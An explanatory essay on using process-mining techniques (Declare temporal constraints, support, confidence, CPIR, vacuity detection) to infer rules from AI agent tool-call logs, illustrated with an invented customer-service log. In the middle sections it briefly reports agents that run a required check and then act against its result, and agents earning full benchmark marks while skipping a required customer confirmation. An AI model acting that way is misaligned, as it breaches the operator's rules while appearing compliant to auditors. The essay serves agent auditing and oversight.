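# What process mining teaches about inferring norms from AI agent logs

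## Event logs, temporal rules and norms

Process mining is a field of data analysis that reconstructs how work happens from the records that software keeps of it. When a hospital treats a patient or an insurer settles a claim, computer systems usually store every step with a name and a time. Process miners use these records to work out which steps occur, in what order, and which orders never occur. Some methods draw a flowchart, while others produce short temporal rules, such as "a refund always comes after an identity check".

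AI agents built on language models leave records with much the same structure. Such an agent handles a request by calling software tools in sequence, for example to look up an order, check an identity and pay a refund. Its operator can store these calls and, with some preparation, treat them as a log. The same mining methods can then be used to look for rules the agent follows in practice, whether or not they are written down. These methods find patterns, but the counts in a log are only partial evidence of whether a pattern is a rule in the stronger sense, something the agent ought to do or treats as binding.

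### Cases, activities and traces

*Efficient Discovery of Understandable Declarative Process Models from Event Logs* (Maggi, Bose and van der Aalst, 2012) sets out the standard vocabulary. An event is one recorded step. It refers to an activity, which is the type of step, and to a case, which is one run through the process. The events of a case, put in order, form a trace, and an event log is a collection of traces. Events often include other data, such as a timestamp, the person or device responsible, or an amount of money.

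*Process Mining and Verification of Properties* (van der Aalst, de Beer and van Dongen, 2005) uses a log of a journal's review process, with 48 papers and 354 events. Each submitted paper is a case. One line of the log records that John invited reviewers for case 0 on 1 January 2005, and later lines record that Nick returned the first review in February and Pete the second in March. The trace for that paper begins ⟨invite reviewers, get review 1, get review 2⟩. Most formal work keeps only this sequence of activity names, so two papers that went through the same steps in the same order have the same trace, even if they took different amounts of time or had different reviewers.

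Process miners mainly use logs for discovery and conformance checking. Discovery derives a model, such as a flowchart or a set of rules, from the log. Conformance checking compares the log with an existing model. Maggi and colleagues add a third activity, enriching an existing model with information from the log, for instance to highlight bottlenecks. Discovery and conformance checking both commonly use fitness, the degree to which a model can replay the traces in the log. A model that permits everything has perfect fitness, so miners also check how much behavior a model permits that does not appear in the log.

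The journal log provides an example of checking conformance to a single rule. The four-eyes principle forbids one person to carry out two particular steps of the same case, even if that person is authorized to do either. When van der Aalst and colleagues applied it to the first and third reviews, 47 of the 48 papers passed. In the remaining one, Trudy had supplied both reviews, rejecting the paper in one and accepting it in the other. The analyst supplied the four-eyes principle, so its status as a real rule is not in question. Discovery instead derives rules from the log, so they are supported by a count rather than by any authority.

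### From flowcharts to constraints

Early methods produced flowcharts. In 1998 Agrawal, Gunopulos and Leymann published a way to mine process models from workflow logs, and Cook and Wolf did something similar for software development. The α algorithm, published in 2004, turns a log into a Petri net, a diagram in which each step can run only when the conditions leading into it hold. It recovered the reviewing process exactly from the journal log. Flowchart-like models have remained the usual product. *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs* (Augusto, Conforti and colleagues, 2017) sorted the discovery methods published since 2011 into 35 families, of which 26 produce step-by-step models and six produce constraints of the kind described below.

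The other line of work began with checking logs against rules. The LTL Checker, the 2005 tool behind the four-eyes example, tested logs directly against formulas of temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". It came with about 60 ready-made properties. In *A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management*, Pesic and van der Aalst (2006) objected to modelling languages that "strictly prescribe how to work" and proposed describing processes by constraints instead. By 2007, Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst had a working prototype, which they presented in *DECLARE*. The name Declare now refers to the standard set of constraint templates. Automatic mining of these constraints from ordinary logs dates from 2011. The first method generated every possible constraint and then checked each one. Maggi and colleagues pointed out that a process with 30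 activities already has 900 candidates for a template with two blanks, and 810,000 for a template with four. They therefore considered only activities that occur together often enough.

Constraints appealed to these researchers because much real work is irregular. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) calls a flowchart closed because it allows only the executions that somebody foresaw, and a set of constraints open because it allows every execution that breaks none of them. Mining a flowchart from loosely organised work tends to produce a "spaghetti model", a tangle of arrows in which nearly every step leads to nearly every other.

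*Declarative workflows* (van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, 2009) uses the example of a hospital's first-aid department treating suspected fractures. An examination comes first. Surgery, fixation and a cast each require an earlier X-ray, while a sling does not. Every patient gets at least one of these four treatments, but never both a cast and fixation. Doctors can give medication at any stage and repeat examinations and X-rays. A few constraints can express all these rules. A flowchart would also have to specify when someone chooses between a cast and fixation, who chooses, and how the loops run, none of which the medical rules require. Pesic and colleagues call this over-specification. In their smallest example, two activities exclude each other, and a flowchart needs an extra decision step with two conditions to express what a constraint can express by ruling out the combination.

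A language-model agent is more like the fracture clinic than an assembly line, because it picks each next step itself and does not always pick the same one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with simulated airline and retail customers, running each task several times with the same instructions and database. Random sampling in the models that played agent and customer was enough to make the conversations differ. Constraints are the natural choice for logs like these, but a list of constraints doesn't show what a typical run looks like. Di Ciccio and Montali also warn that constraints affect one another in ways that are hard to see by reading them one at a time.

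### Six templates and their logic

A template is a constraint with blanks for activities. The response template, for instance, requires that every *a* be followed at some point by a *b*. In the hotel example that Pesic and colleagues use, filling the blanks with "room service" and "bill" gives the rule that every room service must eventually be followed by a bill. Other activities can come in between, and one bill may cover several services.

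Each template has an exact meaning in linear temporal logic over finite traces. A formula in this logic holds or fails at a given position in a trace, and the trace as a whole satisfies the formula if it holds at the first position. The symbols needed here are few:

- □p ("always"): p holds at this position and at every later one.
- ♢p ("eventually"): p holds at this position or at some later one.
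- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that.
- ¬, ∨, → and ↔ have their usual senses of "not", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if".

The logic originally described infinite sequences, which suits a computer system that should never halt. A case is finite, so if a rule says *b* must "eventually" occur, it must occur by the last event.

| Template | Plain meaning | Formula | Keeps it | Breaks it |
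|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence(a) | *a* occurs at least once | ♢a | ⟨b, c, a, c⟩ | ⟨b, c, c⟩ |
| Responded existence(a, b) | if *a* occurs, *b* occurs too, before or after | ♢a → ♢b | ⟨b, c, a, a, c⟩ | ⟨c, a, a, c⟩ |
| Response(a, b) | after every *a* there is a later *b* | □(a → ♢b) | ⟨c, a, a, c, b⟩ | ⟨b, a, c, c⟩ |
| Precedence(a, b) | *b* occurs only if *a* has occurred earlier | (¬b U a) ∨ □¬b | ⟨c, a, c, b, b⟩ | ⟨c, c, b, b⟩ |
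| Not succession(a, b) | once *a* has occurred, *b* never comes after it | □(a → ¬♢b) | ⟨b, b, c, a, a⟩ | ⟨a, a, c, b, b⟩ |
| Co-existence(a, b) | *a* and *b* both occur, or neither does | ♢a ↔ ♢b | ⟨c, a, c, b, b⟩ | ⟨c, a, c⟩ |

The example traces come from Di Ciccio and Montali. The precedence formula means that either no *b* occurs until an *a* has occurred, or no *b* occurs at all. The event that makes a constraint apply is called its activation. For response, the activation is *a*. For precedence, it is *b*, because each *b* requires an earlier *a*. A trace with no activation also satisfies the constraint, but only because the constraint never applied.

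Software checks these formulas by turning each one into a finite-state automaton that reads a trace one activity at a time. Response(a, b) needs only two states. The automaton starts in an accepting state, leaves it at an *a*, returns to it at the next *b*, and accepts the trace if it ends in that state. Precedence(a, b) is satisfied for the rest of the run if *a* comes first and permanently violated if *b* does. A monitor can therefore report a broken precedence rule as soon as it breaks, and may even block the offending step. It can't report a broken response rule until the run is over, because the missing *b* could always be the next event.

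A template can also require less than the sentence it formalizes. "No refund before an identity check" becomes Precedence(verify_identity, issue_refund), which a run with one check followed by two refunds satisfies. Requiring a fresh check for each refund takes a stricter template, alternate precedence, which requires an *a* before every *b* and no other *b* in between. Neither template covers the result of the check. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow long sets of standing instructions, lists four common failure patterns, one of which is that agents run the check a rule requires and then act against the result. In one run, the agent re-examined an approval message, mistook its sender, a junior analyst, for the finance controller and carried on, even though it had already retrieved the facts that showed who the sender was. If the log recorded only activity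 names, the run would appear compliant.

### An invented log of 1,000 agent runs

The following example, including all its numbers, is invented to show what such rules do on agent data. A shop's customer-service agent has handled 1,000 requests, and its log has one trace per run and one event per tool call. An ordinary refund might leave the trace ⟨look_up_order, verify_identity, issue_refund, close_ticket⟩.

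| Activity in the invented log | Runs that contain it |
|---|---|
| look_up_order | 900 |
| close_ticket | 980 |
| verify_identity | 500 |
| issue_refund | 400 |
| delete_account | 5 |

In 882 of the 900 runs with an order lookup, a ticket closure comes after the lookup. In 392 of the 400 runs with a refund, an identity check comes before the refund. All 5 account deletions come after an identity check.

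Each fact corresponds to a constraint from the table. Response(look_up_order, close_ticket) holds in 882 of the 900 runs that activate it, Precedence(verify_identity, issue_refund) in 392 of 400, and Precedence(verify_identity, delete_account) in 5 of 5. Miners summarize such counts with two measures. Roughly, support is how much of the log is evidence for a rule, and confidence is how reliably the rule holds when it is activated.

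The refund rule requires an identity check before each refund. The reverse rule, Response(verify_identity, issue_refund), requires a refund after each check, and the invented log supports it much less well. It fails in at least 100 runs, because 500 runs contain a check and only 400 contain a refund. This is expected if the check also serves other purposes, such as deleting an account.

### Habit, software or norm

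Suppose a process-mining algorithm finds that refunds in this invented log come after identity checks 98% of the time. That is a regularity, meaning a pattern in the log, whatever its cause. It could have at least three quite different causes.

The agent's identity check could be a habit. The language model behind the agent may have learned from many examples that support staff ask who you are before they do anything else. If so, nobody told it to ask, nothing would stop it from skipping the question, and it treats the eight unchecked refunds no differently from the others. Much of human life is also orderly without rules. In *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data*, Tax (2019) mined smart-home logs, where sensors record people's daily activities and no official procedure governs them, and still found frequent patterns. Tax notes that business logs are often more orderly because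 a prescribed process was in place while people did the work, so intuitions formed on business logs may not carry over to agents.

The software may be enforcing the pattern. The refund tool may block payment unless it finds a verified customer, leaving the agent no choice. Yao and colleagues built test environments with both restrictions enforced by the software and restrictions that depend on the agent. If the agent tries to use a payment method missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the airline's baggage allowances exist only in the policy document. The agent must enter how many bags the passenger pays for, and the booking tool does not correct the number. Eight exceptions do not rule out a software restriction on refunds either. The shop may have added it a few days into the period, eight customers may have verified themselves on the website beforehand, or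 the logging may have dropped eight events.

It could also be a norm, meaning a standard that behaviour ought to meet, or that the agent treats as binding, and that can be broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms in human groups as rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which typically show up as regularities that social sanctions help maintain. On this reading, the shop's policy requires a check, the agent mostly complies, and the eight refunds are breaches, some of which may be justified. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on how institutions regulate agents, gives the example of a driver who speeds in an emergency, and criticises hard-wired compliance for leaving no room for such exceptions.

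In the literature on multi-agent systems, building a norm into the software is called regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) explains that regimentation makes the bad behaviour impossible, whereas sanctions discourage it but leave it possible. So the software explanation and the norm explanation can both be true, if the shop locked the refund tool because its policy required a check. Each explanation can also hold at a different time. A shop may start with a written policy and install a lock later, after repeated breaches, and the log will show only that the exceptions stop.

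Declare's formulas do not distinguish mandatory constraints, which the system forces users to follow, from optional ones, which users may break after reading a warning. In the hotel example of Pesic and colleagues, a bill must follow every room service. A bill after extra cleaning is optional, because management wants to charge for cleaning only when the guest behaved irresponsibly, and the receptionist decides. Both rules use the same response template and the same formula. They differ in a software setting and in whether the diagram shows a solid or a dashed line, and a miner cannot recover either from a list of completed activities.

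The difference matters to anyone auditing the shop's agent. A habit may vanish when the shop moves to a new model, because nothing enforces it. A lock survives a change of model but can disappear when the refund tool is updated. If there is a norm, someone should look into the eight refunds; otherwise, they may be in order.

Most of the better evidence lies outside the sequence of activity names. The refund tool's code would show whether there is a lock, and the policy document would show whether the shop has laid down a rule, though not whether the agent takes it into account. A log that records refused calls as well as successful ones can also help, because a lock would produce error messages whenever the agent tried to refund an unverified customer. If there is a norm, the log may show a response to a breach. In *Governing Governance*, a passenger who boards a train without a ticket owes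 a fine, and one who refuses to pay it has to leave the train. In a shop, the equivalent might be a reversed refund or a complaint from a supervisor. Good results are weaker evidence. Yao and colleagues score a run by the final state of the database and the information the customer received, and they acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return without the explicit customer confirmation their policy requires.

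The five account deletions in the invented log are the hardest to interpret, even though the agent checked identity before every one. A lock on the deletion tool would produce this record, and so would a norm that the agent respects. A fairly loose habit could also produce it. If the agent checked identities out of habit before nine in ten deletions, each time independently of the others, the chance of five checks in five deletions would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%.

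## Support and confidence: a Dutch municipal log

Checking every possible constraint soon becomes impractical, because the number of candidates is the number of activities raised to the power of the number of blanks in the template. The 900 and 810,000 candidates mentioned earlier are 30² and 30⁴. Declare has dozens of templates, so a program that checked every candidate would go through the log millions of times, and some logs hold millions of events.

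A list of every rule that holds in a log is slow to produce, and it is also long, repetitive and full of trivia. A response rule about an activity that never occurs holds in any log, and whenever Response(a, b) holds, the weaker responded existence holds too. Maggi and colleagues used a search that proposes fewer candidate rules to save time, and a separate set of measures to discard the uninteresting ones. They tried both on a log from a Dutch municipality.

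### The Apriori search

Agrawal and Srikant published the Apriori algorithm in 1994 for finding association rules, such as which products shoppers tend to buy together. It relies on the fact that a set of items can't occur more often than any smaller set inside it. If few traces contain *d*, then few contain both *a* and *d*, so the program doesn't need to count that pair.

Maggi and colleagues illustrate the search with a log of five traces:

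| Trace | Activities that occur in it |
|---|---|
| ⟨e, a, b, a, a, c, e⟩ | *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* |
| ⟨e, a, a, b, c, e⟩ | *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* |
| ⟨e, a, a, d, d, e⟩ | *a*, *d* and *e* |
| ⟨b, b, c, c⟩ | *b* and *c* |
| ⟨e, a, a, c, d, e⟩ | *a*, *c*, *d* and *e* |

The aim is to find sets of activities that occur together in more than half of the traces, in any order.

1. The program first counts single activities. *a*, *c* and *e* each occur in four traces (80%), *b* in three (60%) and *d* in two (40%). It drops *d*, and with it every larger set that contains *d*.
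2. The four remaining activities form six pairs. {a, e} occurs in 80% of the traces, and {a, c}, {b, c} and {c, e} in 60%. {a, b} and {b, e} reach only 40%, so the program drops them.
3. Only one set of three, {a, c, e}, is made up entirely of surviving pairs. It occurs in 60% of the traces and stays. No set of four is possible, so the search ends.

The program then fills the blanks of each template with the surviving pairs, in both orders. Four pairs give eight candidates, and combining each of the four surviving activities with itself gives four more, for a total of 12 instead of 25. In simulated logs with 15 activities, where a set had to occur in at least 40% of traces, the search left an average of 126 candidates instead of 225 for templates with two blanks, and 8,800 instead of 50,625 for templates with four.

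The search can also treat the absence of an activity as an item. Three of the five traces contain *b* and *c* but no *d*, which suggests a rule that cases with *b* and *c* do not contain *d*.

A frequent pair is still only a candidate, because Apriori finds activities that occur together and the program has to check each order separately. For example, *a* and *e* occur together in four traces. In all four, an *e* follows every *a*, so Response(a, e) holds. The reverse rule, Response(e, a), fails in all four because each trace ends with an *e*.

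### Four measures

The second phase scores the candidates. Write A for the activity that activates a rule and B for the other activity. supp(A) is the share of traces that contain A, and supp(rule) is the share of traces in which A occurs and the rule holds. (Maggi and colleagues also exclude traces in which a stronger constraint holds.) The four measures are:

- Support = supp(rule)
- Confidence = supp(rule) / supp(A)
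- Interest factor = supp(rule) / (supp(A) × supp(B))
- Conditional-probability increment ratio (CPIR) = (supp(rule) − supp(A) × supp(B)) / (supp(A) × (1 − supp(B)))

The interest factor, which Brin and colleagues proposed in 1997, compares how often the rule holds with supp(A) × supp(B), the share of traces that would contain both A and B if the two were independent. A value of 1 means that the rule holds as often as expected by chance, and a value further from 1 points to a stronger connection.

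CPIR comes from work by Wu and colleagues on association rules. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by supp(A) simplifies it to (confidence − supp(B)) / (1 − supp(B)). Here supp(B) is B's base rate in the log, and CPIR is how much A raises the probability of B above that rate, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. It is 0 if B is equally likely with or without A, and 1 if the rule never fails.

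In the five-trace log, Response(a, e) has a support of 0.8 and a confidence of 1. Its interest factor is 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8) = 1.25 and its CPIR is 1.

Both newer measures have a weakness with rules about order, because supp(B) counts every trace that contains B, wherever B occurs in it. Response(e, a) never holds in a trace with an *e*, so its support is 0 and the formula gives a CPIR of −4. Maggi and colleagues take a negative CPIR to mean that the two activities are negatively related, but here every trace that contains *e* also contains *a*, only in the wrong order.

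An insurance example shows why confidence needs the extra help. Maggi and colleagues simulated logs from a model of claim handling with five constraints, and they print four rules mined from a log of 250 cases:

| Mined rule | Support | Confidence | Interest factor | CPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire response follows contact with the hospital | 0.400 | 0.925 | 1.028 | 0.259 |
| No high insurance check follows contact with the hospital | 0.432 | 1.000 | 1.633 | 1.000 |
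| Cases with a phone notification also have a questionnaire response | 0.712 | 0.903 | 1.000 | 0.035 |
| Cases with a high medical history also have a high insurance check | 0.496 | 1.000 | 1.633 | 0.999 |

All four rules have a confidence above 0.9. But judging by the figures, about 90% of all cases contain a questionnaire response, so knowing that a phone notification occurred barely helps an analyst predict whether a response will arrive. The two rules with a CPIR near 1 are among the five that Maggi and colleagues built into the model, and the other two are by-products. Four rules are too few to estimate an error rate, but CPIR separates the built-in rules from the by-products by a wide margin, while confidence barely separates them. Support doesn't help, since the rule with the highest support is the least informative.

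### From 45 constraints to nine

The municipal log records requests for extracts from the civil registry. It has 3,760 cases, 19,060 events (about five per case) and 26 activities. Maggi and colleagues searched it using three templates (precedence, response and not succession), which give 3 × 26², or 2,028, possible constraints.

| Method | Required of each constraint | Constraints found | Time |
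|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 2,028 candidates | Support of at least 30% | 45 | 1,711 seconds |
| Check all 2,028 candidates | Support of at least 50% | 33 | 1,743 seconds |
| Apriori search and new measures | Support above 50%, CPIR above 0.7 | 9 | 76 seconds |

Raising the support threshold shortened the list but saved no time, because the program still had to check every candidate. The new method cut the time from about half an hour to just over a minute.

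Maggi and colleagues report that the exhaustive method and Apriori always lead to the same model after the same pruning. So Apriori explains the speed gain, but the drop from 33 constraints to nine must come almost entirely from the CPIR threshold. The researchers don't explain why they set that threshold at 0.7. They also use a threshold of 0.85, again without explaining it, to choose which of the nine constraints to draw in black as more relevant and which to draw in gray.

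Maggi and colleagues did not test whether the nine constraints are real rules. The paper reports no comparison with the municipality's procedures and no interviews with the staff who issue the extracts. It also does not examine the discarded constraints, some of which may have been real rules. Maggi and colleagues call the smaller model understandable, and nine arrows are surely easier to read than 45, but the constraints they represent could still be wrong.

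In a later paper, *On the Discovery of Declarative Control Flows for Artful Processes*, Di Ciccio and Mecella (2015) did ask someone who knew the work to check the constraints they mined. They used the email folders of a colleague who managed European research projects, and found more than 350 constraints above a support threshold of 80%, or about 200 after removing redundant ones. The colleague went through the list and judged about 80% of the constraints right. Fourteen of these revealed something surprising about the work. Seven constraints on the list were "utterly wrong".

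That is a good result for a process nobody had written down, but a rule above the support threshold still had roughly a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The test used a single judge and counted a constraint as right if it made sense given the colleague's experience, so a habit could pass as well as an obligation. Nobody could count the rules the miner had missed, because there was no complete list to compare against.

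### Two rules with the same confidence

In the invented log of 1,000 customer-service runs, two rules have the same confidence. The agent closes the ticket after 98% of order look-ups (882 of 900 runs), and it checks identity before 98% of refunds (392 of 400 runs). The other measures tell them apart:

| Invented log | Look-up is followed by closing | Refund is preceded by the identity check |
|---|---|---|
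| supp(A) | 0.900 (look-up) | 0.400 (refund) |
| supp(B) | 0.980 (closing) | 0.500 (check) |
| Support | 0.882 | 0.392 |
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Interest factor | 0.882 / (0.900 × 0.980) = 1.00 | 0.392 / (0.400 × 0.500) = 1.96 |
| CPIR | (0.882 − 0.882) / (0.900 × 0.020) = 0 | (0.392 − 0.200) / (0.400 × 0.500) = 0.96 |

The first rule is spurious because the agent closes nearly every ticket, whether or not it looks up the order. Of the 1,000 runs, 980 (98%) contain a closing. So do 98 of the 100 runs without a look-up, unless the agent closed some tickets before looking up the order.

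Identity checks, by contrast, are clearly associated with refunds. The agent made a check in half of all runs, but before 98% of refunds. Of the 600 runs without a refund, at most 108 (18%) included a check.

Despite this result, the shop may well have a firm policy that the agent must close every ticket. That rule would be Existence(close_ticket), which has no activation, and the look-up rule is a misleading fragment of it. The interest factor and CPIR measure dependence between two activities, so they cannot detect a duty that applies in every run. A high score is also ambiguous, because a CPIR of 0.96 for the refund rule is equally compatible with a habit, a software lock or a norm.

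Thresholds matter as much as the choice of measure. With the municipal settings, the look-up rule would pass on support and fail on CPIR, as it should. The refund rule is more informative, but it would fail on support. At most 400 of the 1,000 runs contain both a refund and a check, so the Apriori search would drop the pair before computing its CPIR. It would drop the account-deletion rule, which has five activations, even sooner.

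### The same words for different numbers

So far, support and confidence have been based on counts of traces. Other researchers count events, which can give very different results. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (Schönig, 2015) notes that process mining has two definitions of both terms and adopts the one used by Di Ciccio et al. There, support is the share of activations that satisfy the rule, and confidence is support multiplied by the share of traces with at least one activation.

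Schönig's example log has four traces: ⟨a, b, c⟩, ⟨b, c⟩, ⟨a, d, c⟩ and ⟨a, a, b, c⟩. The rule Response(a, b) gets these scores:

| Response(a, b) | Counting traces | Counting events |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 2 of 4 traces activate and keep it: 0.50 | 3 of 4 *a*'s have a later *b*: 0.75 |
| Confidence | 2 of the 3 traces with an *a* keep it: 0.67 | 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.56 |

Schönig's queries keep a constraint if its support is above 0.7 and its confidence is above 0.5. The rule passes when the program counts events, but fails when it counts traces because its support is then 0.50.

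Support and confidence nearly swap meanings between the trace-based and event-based versions. Event-based support measures how reliably the rule holds after an activation, as trace-based confidence does, while event-based confidence falls when activations are rare. If every run with a refund in the invented log has exactly one, the refund rule has a support of 0.392 and a confidence of 0.98 by trace, but a support of 0.98 and a confidence of 0.392 by event.

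Advice about which measure to use can be right under one definition and wrong under another. In *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics*, Yeshchenko, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2019) look for changes in a process over time, and they prefer confidence to support so that rare activities don't distort the result. This makes sense under their event-based definition. In their example, a rule holds at eight of ten activations, which gives a support of 0.8, but only six of seven traces contain an activation, which lowers the confidence to 0.69. An analyst who followed the same advice with the trace-based formulas would pick the measure that ignores rarity.

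The two versions differ more when events repeat, and agents often repeat tool calls. Suppose that in the eight invented runs without a prior identity check, the agent issued ten refunds each, while every other refund run had one. The rule would still hold for 98% of traces, but for only 392 of 472 refunds, or 83%. The shop can use the first figure to see how many runs broke the rule and the second to see how many refunds did. Both are legitimate, but a report that gives "98% confidence" without saying whether it counted runs or refunds leaves out something the shop needs to know.

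In *Measuring the Interestingness of Temporal Logic Behavioral Specifications in Process Mining* (2021), Cecconi, De Giacomo and colleagues name these inconsistent definitions as one of two major problems with measuring rules. The other is that process miners have mostly ignored the many alternatives to support and confidence that other fields developed.

### Deriving measures from if-then rules

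They solve this by treating every temporal rule as a statement of the form "if A, then B" and estimating probabilities for its parts. A, the activator, is the condition under which the rule applies. B, the target, is what should then be true. Either can be any formula in temporal logic, including one about the past.

Precedence(d, c) requires a *d* before any *c*. In the trace ⟨a, b, c, d, f, c, e, c, h⟩, the activator, "this event is a *c*", is true at three of the nine events, so its probability is 3/9. The target, "a *d* has occurred", is true at the six events from the *d* onwards, so its probability is 6/9. Both are true at two events, so their joint probability is 2/9.

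Any measure built from such probabilities can now be calculated. Support is 2/9. Confidence is the probability of the target given the activator, or 2/3. Lift, also called the interest factor, is (2/9) / (3/9 × 6/9), or 1. Two-thirds of *c*'s come after a *d*, the same share as for events of any kind (counting the *d* itself), so on this trace the rule is no better than chance. Cecconi and colleagues list 37 measures, and their software can compute them for a single trace or a whole log. It reads each trace twice, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of events.

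The user still has to decide what counts as an activation, and this can change support a lot. Take the rule "if *a* occurs, *b* occurs too" on the trace ⟨d, a, b, c, a⟩. Support is 2/5 if each *a* counts as an activation, 5/5 if every event in a trace with an *a* counts, and 1/5 if only the first event of the trace counts. Confidence is 1 in all three cases. Cecconi and colleagues regard none of these definitions as wrong, so an auditor needs to see the exact formula along with the score.

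They consider support and confidence insufficient because each captures only one aspect of a rule. Support measures how often a rule applies and holds, and confidence measures how reliably it holds when it applies. Both can be high by coincidence. Confidence doesn't depend on how often B occurs without A, which is how the look-up rule reached 98%.

The measures also differ in whether they have fixed reference points. Lift always equals 1 when A and B are independent, but its value for a rule without exceptions depends on how common B is. Confidence is always 1 for a rule without exceptions, but can take any value under independence. The certainty factor, one of the measures on their list, is always 0 under independence and 1 for a rule without exceptions. It has the same formula as CPIR.

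A rule that Cecconi and colleagues wrote for a hospital log of sepsis patients shows the difference on real data. It requires an admission to normal care to come either after intravenous liquid or before a particular blood test. Its confidence is 0.82, only slightly above the target's overall probability of 0.79. The lift is 1.04 and the certainty factor is 0.14. Cecconi and colleagues interpret the lift above 1 as a sign of dependence, but any dependence is weak.

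### Which measures find the right rules?

Cecconi and colleagues also tested the measures against known rules. In one experiment they simulated a log from 16 constraints and mined it with loose thresholds, which gave about 1,310 candidates. They then ranked the candidates by each measure and counted how many of the original constraints came near the top. In another they used the sepsis log, with 1,050 cases. The known rules there were 100 constraints they had translated from a treatment model that other researchers drew up with medical experts.

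Support ranked around the middle of 36 measures in the simulation and 31st on the sepsis log. Confidence did much better, tying for first in the simulation and for second on the sepsis log, where about half of the rules it ranked highly were in the reference set. Lift ranked 16th in the simulation and 29th on the sepsis log, and the certainty factor ranked 17th in both.

Cecconi and colleagues point out that the simulated rules had no violations by design, which favors any measure that gives unbroken rules its top score, so this result contradicts the case against confidence less than it seems to at first. The sepsis reference set may also disadvantage lift, because more than half of its 100 constraints forbid one step from following another. If the forbidden step is rare anyway, the prohibition's target is true almost everywhere, so lift stays close to 1 even if the hospital takes the prohibition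 seriously. This would be a problem for anyone auditing an agent, since many of the most important rules prohibit things that seldom happen.

The results support using lift or CPIR alongside confidence to question rules that look reliable, but not ranking rules by dependence alone. Cecconi and colleagues leave open which combination of measures suits which purpose. How the measures react to errors in the log also matters.

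### Scoring a whole set of rules

An auditor usually wants to know how well an agent follows a set of rules, but averaging the scores for individual rules can mislead. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two medical rules. One applies 100 times and always holds, and the other applies twice and fails once. Their average confidence is 75%, although only one of the 102 activations led to a violation.

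An average of the rules' individual scores can also overstate how well they hold as a set. In another example, a trace consists of six different activities, and each of six rules forbids a different one. Each rule holds at five of the six events, so the average score is 0.83. But every event breaks one of the rules, so the full set holds at none of them and scores 0.

Cecconi and colleagues score a set of rules as one large if-then rule. An event activates the set if it activates at least one rule, and it satisfies the set if it breaks none of the rules it activates. They compute proportions within each trace, then average across traces so that long traces don't count for more than short ones. If one trace of 100 events complies throughout and another of ten events violates the rules throughout, 91% of events comply, but the log scores 50%.

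The two frameworks also define support differently. The 2021 framework computes a rule's support in a log by averaging how reliably the rule holds in each trace, counting traces that never activate it as zero. The 2023 framework averages the share of all events that both activate and satisfy the rule. For a five-trace log in the earlier paper, the first method gives 0.67 and the second gives 0.44.

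Cecconi and colleagues then ran three mining programs on real logs at increasing confidence thresholds and scored each set of rules the programs returned. On three of the seven logs, every program returned sets whose overall confidence was below the threshold that each rule had passed individually, even at thresholds above 0.7. On the other logs, this happened only at lower thresholds. The researchers compare this drop in confidence to the multiple testing problem in statistics, where judging many hypotheses as if they were independent leads to wrong conclusions. An operator who asks for rules that hold 80% of the time may therefore get a set that the agent follows as a whole less than 80% of the time.

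Rules with perfect confidence can also differ widely in support and lift. Cecconi and colleagues mined 238 rules from the sepsis log, all without a single violation, and divided them at random into five groups. All five groups had a confidence of 1, but their support ranged from 0.003 to 0.683, which means that one group concerned hardly any of the hospital's recorded activity and another applied to most of it. Their lift ranged from about 1.5 to almost 90.

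The probabilities behind these scores depend on the log containing every trace the process can produce. This is a strong assumption, which Cecconi and colleagues state and hope to remove. A log from a registry office with a fixed procedure might come close to meeting it, but a log from an agent that chooses its own next step probably won't, because run 1,001 may follow a sequence that none of the first 1,000 did.

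## Rules that are never triggered, redundant or contradictory

A run can satisfy a rule because the agent did what the rule requires, or because the situation the rule covers never came up. A program that only looks for violations scores both cases the same. Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues (2018), in *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log*, illustrate the problem with a log of 1,001 traces. In 1,000 of them, someone eats and then measures their glucose level. In the other, someone drinks water and then measures their glucose level.

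| Rule | Traces that keep it | Traces that test it |
|---|---|---|
| A glucose measurement follows every meal | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| A glucose measurement follows every drink of water | 1,001 | 1 |

Both rules score 100%, although the log contains a thousand tests of one and a single test of the other. The remaining traces satisfy the water rule vacuously, because nobody in them drinks water.

Support, as used in this reference, excludes vacuous traces. It is 99.9% for the meal rule and 0.1% for the water rule, while confidence is 1 for both. But a program can calculate these figures only if its input specifies which event activates each rule. Researchers had specified this by hand for each Declare template, so an analyst who invented a new kind of rule had no definition of activation for it.

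### Detecting relevance in any temporal rule

Di Ciccio and colleagues give an example of a rule outside the standard templates: whenever a customer finalizes an order and then pays for it, a delivery and then a receipt must follow. This rule is activated only if the customer does both, in that order.

One older technique, by Kupferman and Vardi, works for any formula. It replaces each part of the formula in turn with "true" or "false" and checks whether the trace would then break the rule. If changing some part makes no difference, the trace counts as vacuous. However, the result depends on how the formula is written. Di Ciccio and colleagues show that the technique gives different results for two equivalent formulas for the same standard template, alternate response. Under one of them, no trace could count as a real test of the rule.

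Their own method ignores the wording and looks at what each event does to the rule's status. At any point in a trace, a rule has one of four statuses:

- **Permanently satisfied:** the trace keeps the rule, and nothing that happens later can break it.
- **Temporarily satisfied:** the trace keeps the rule so far, but could still break it.
- **Temporarily violated:** the trace would break the rule if it ended now, but a later event could repair it.
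- **Permanently violated:** the trace has broken the rule, and nothing can repair it.

An event is relevant to a rule if it changes this status or the activities the rule permits next. A trace satisfies a rule non-vacuously if it complies with the rule and contains at least one relevant event.

In the trace ⟨drink, measure, eat, measure, measure, eat, eat, measure⟩, the drink and the first measurement don't affect the meal rule. The first meal makes the rule temporarily violated, and the next measurement satisfies it again. The measurement after that is irrelevant. The second meal creates a new obligation, the third adds nothing, and the last measurement fulfills that obligation. Four of the eight events are therefore relevant.

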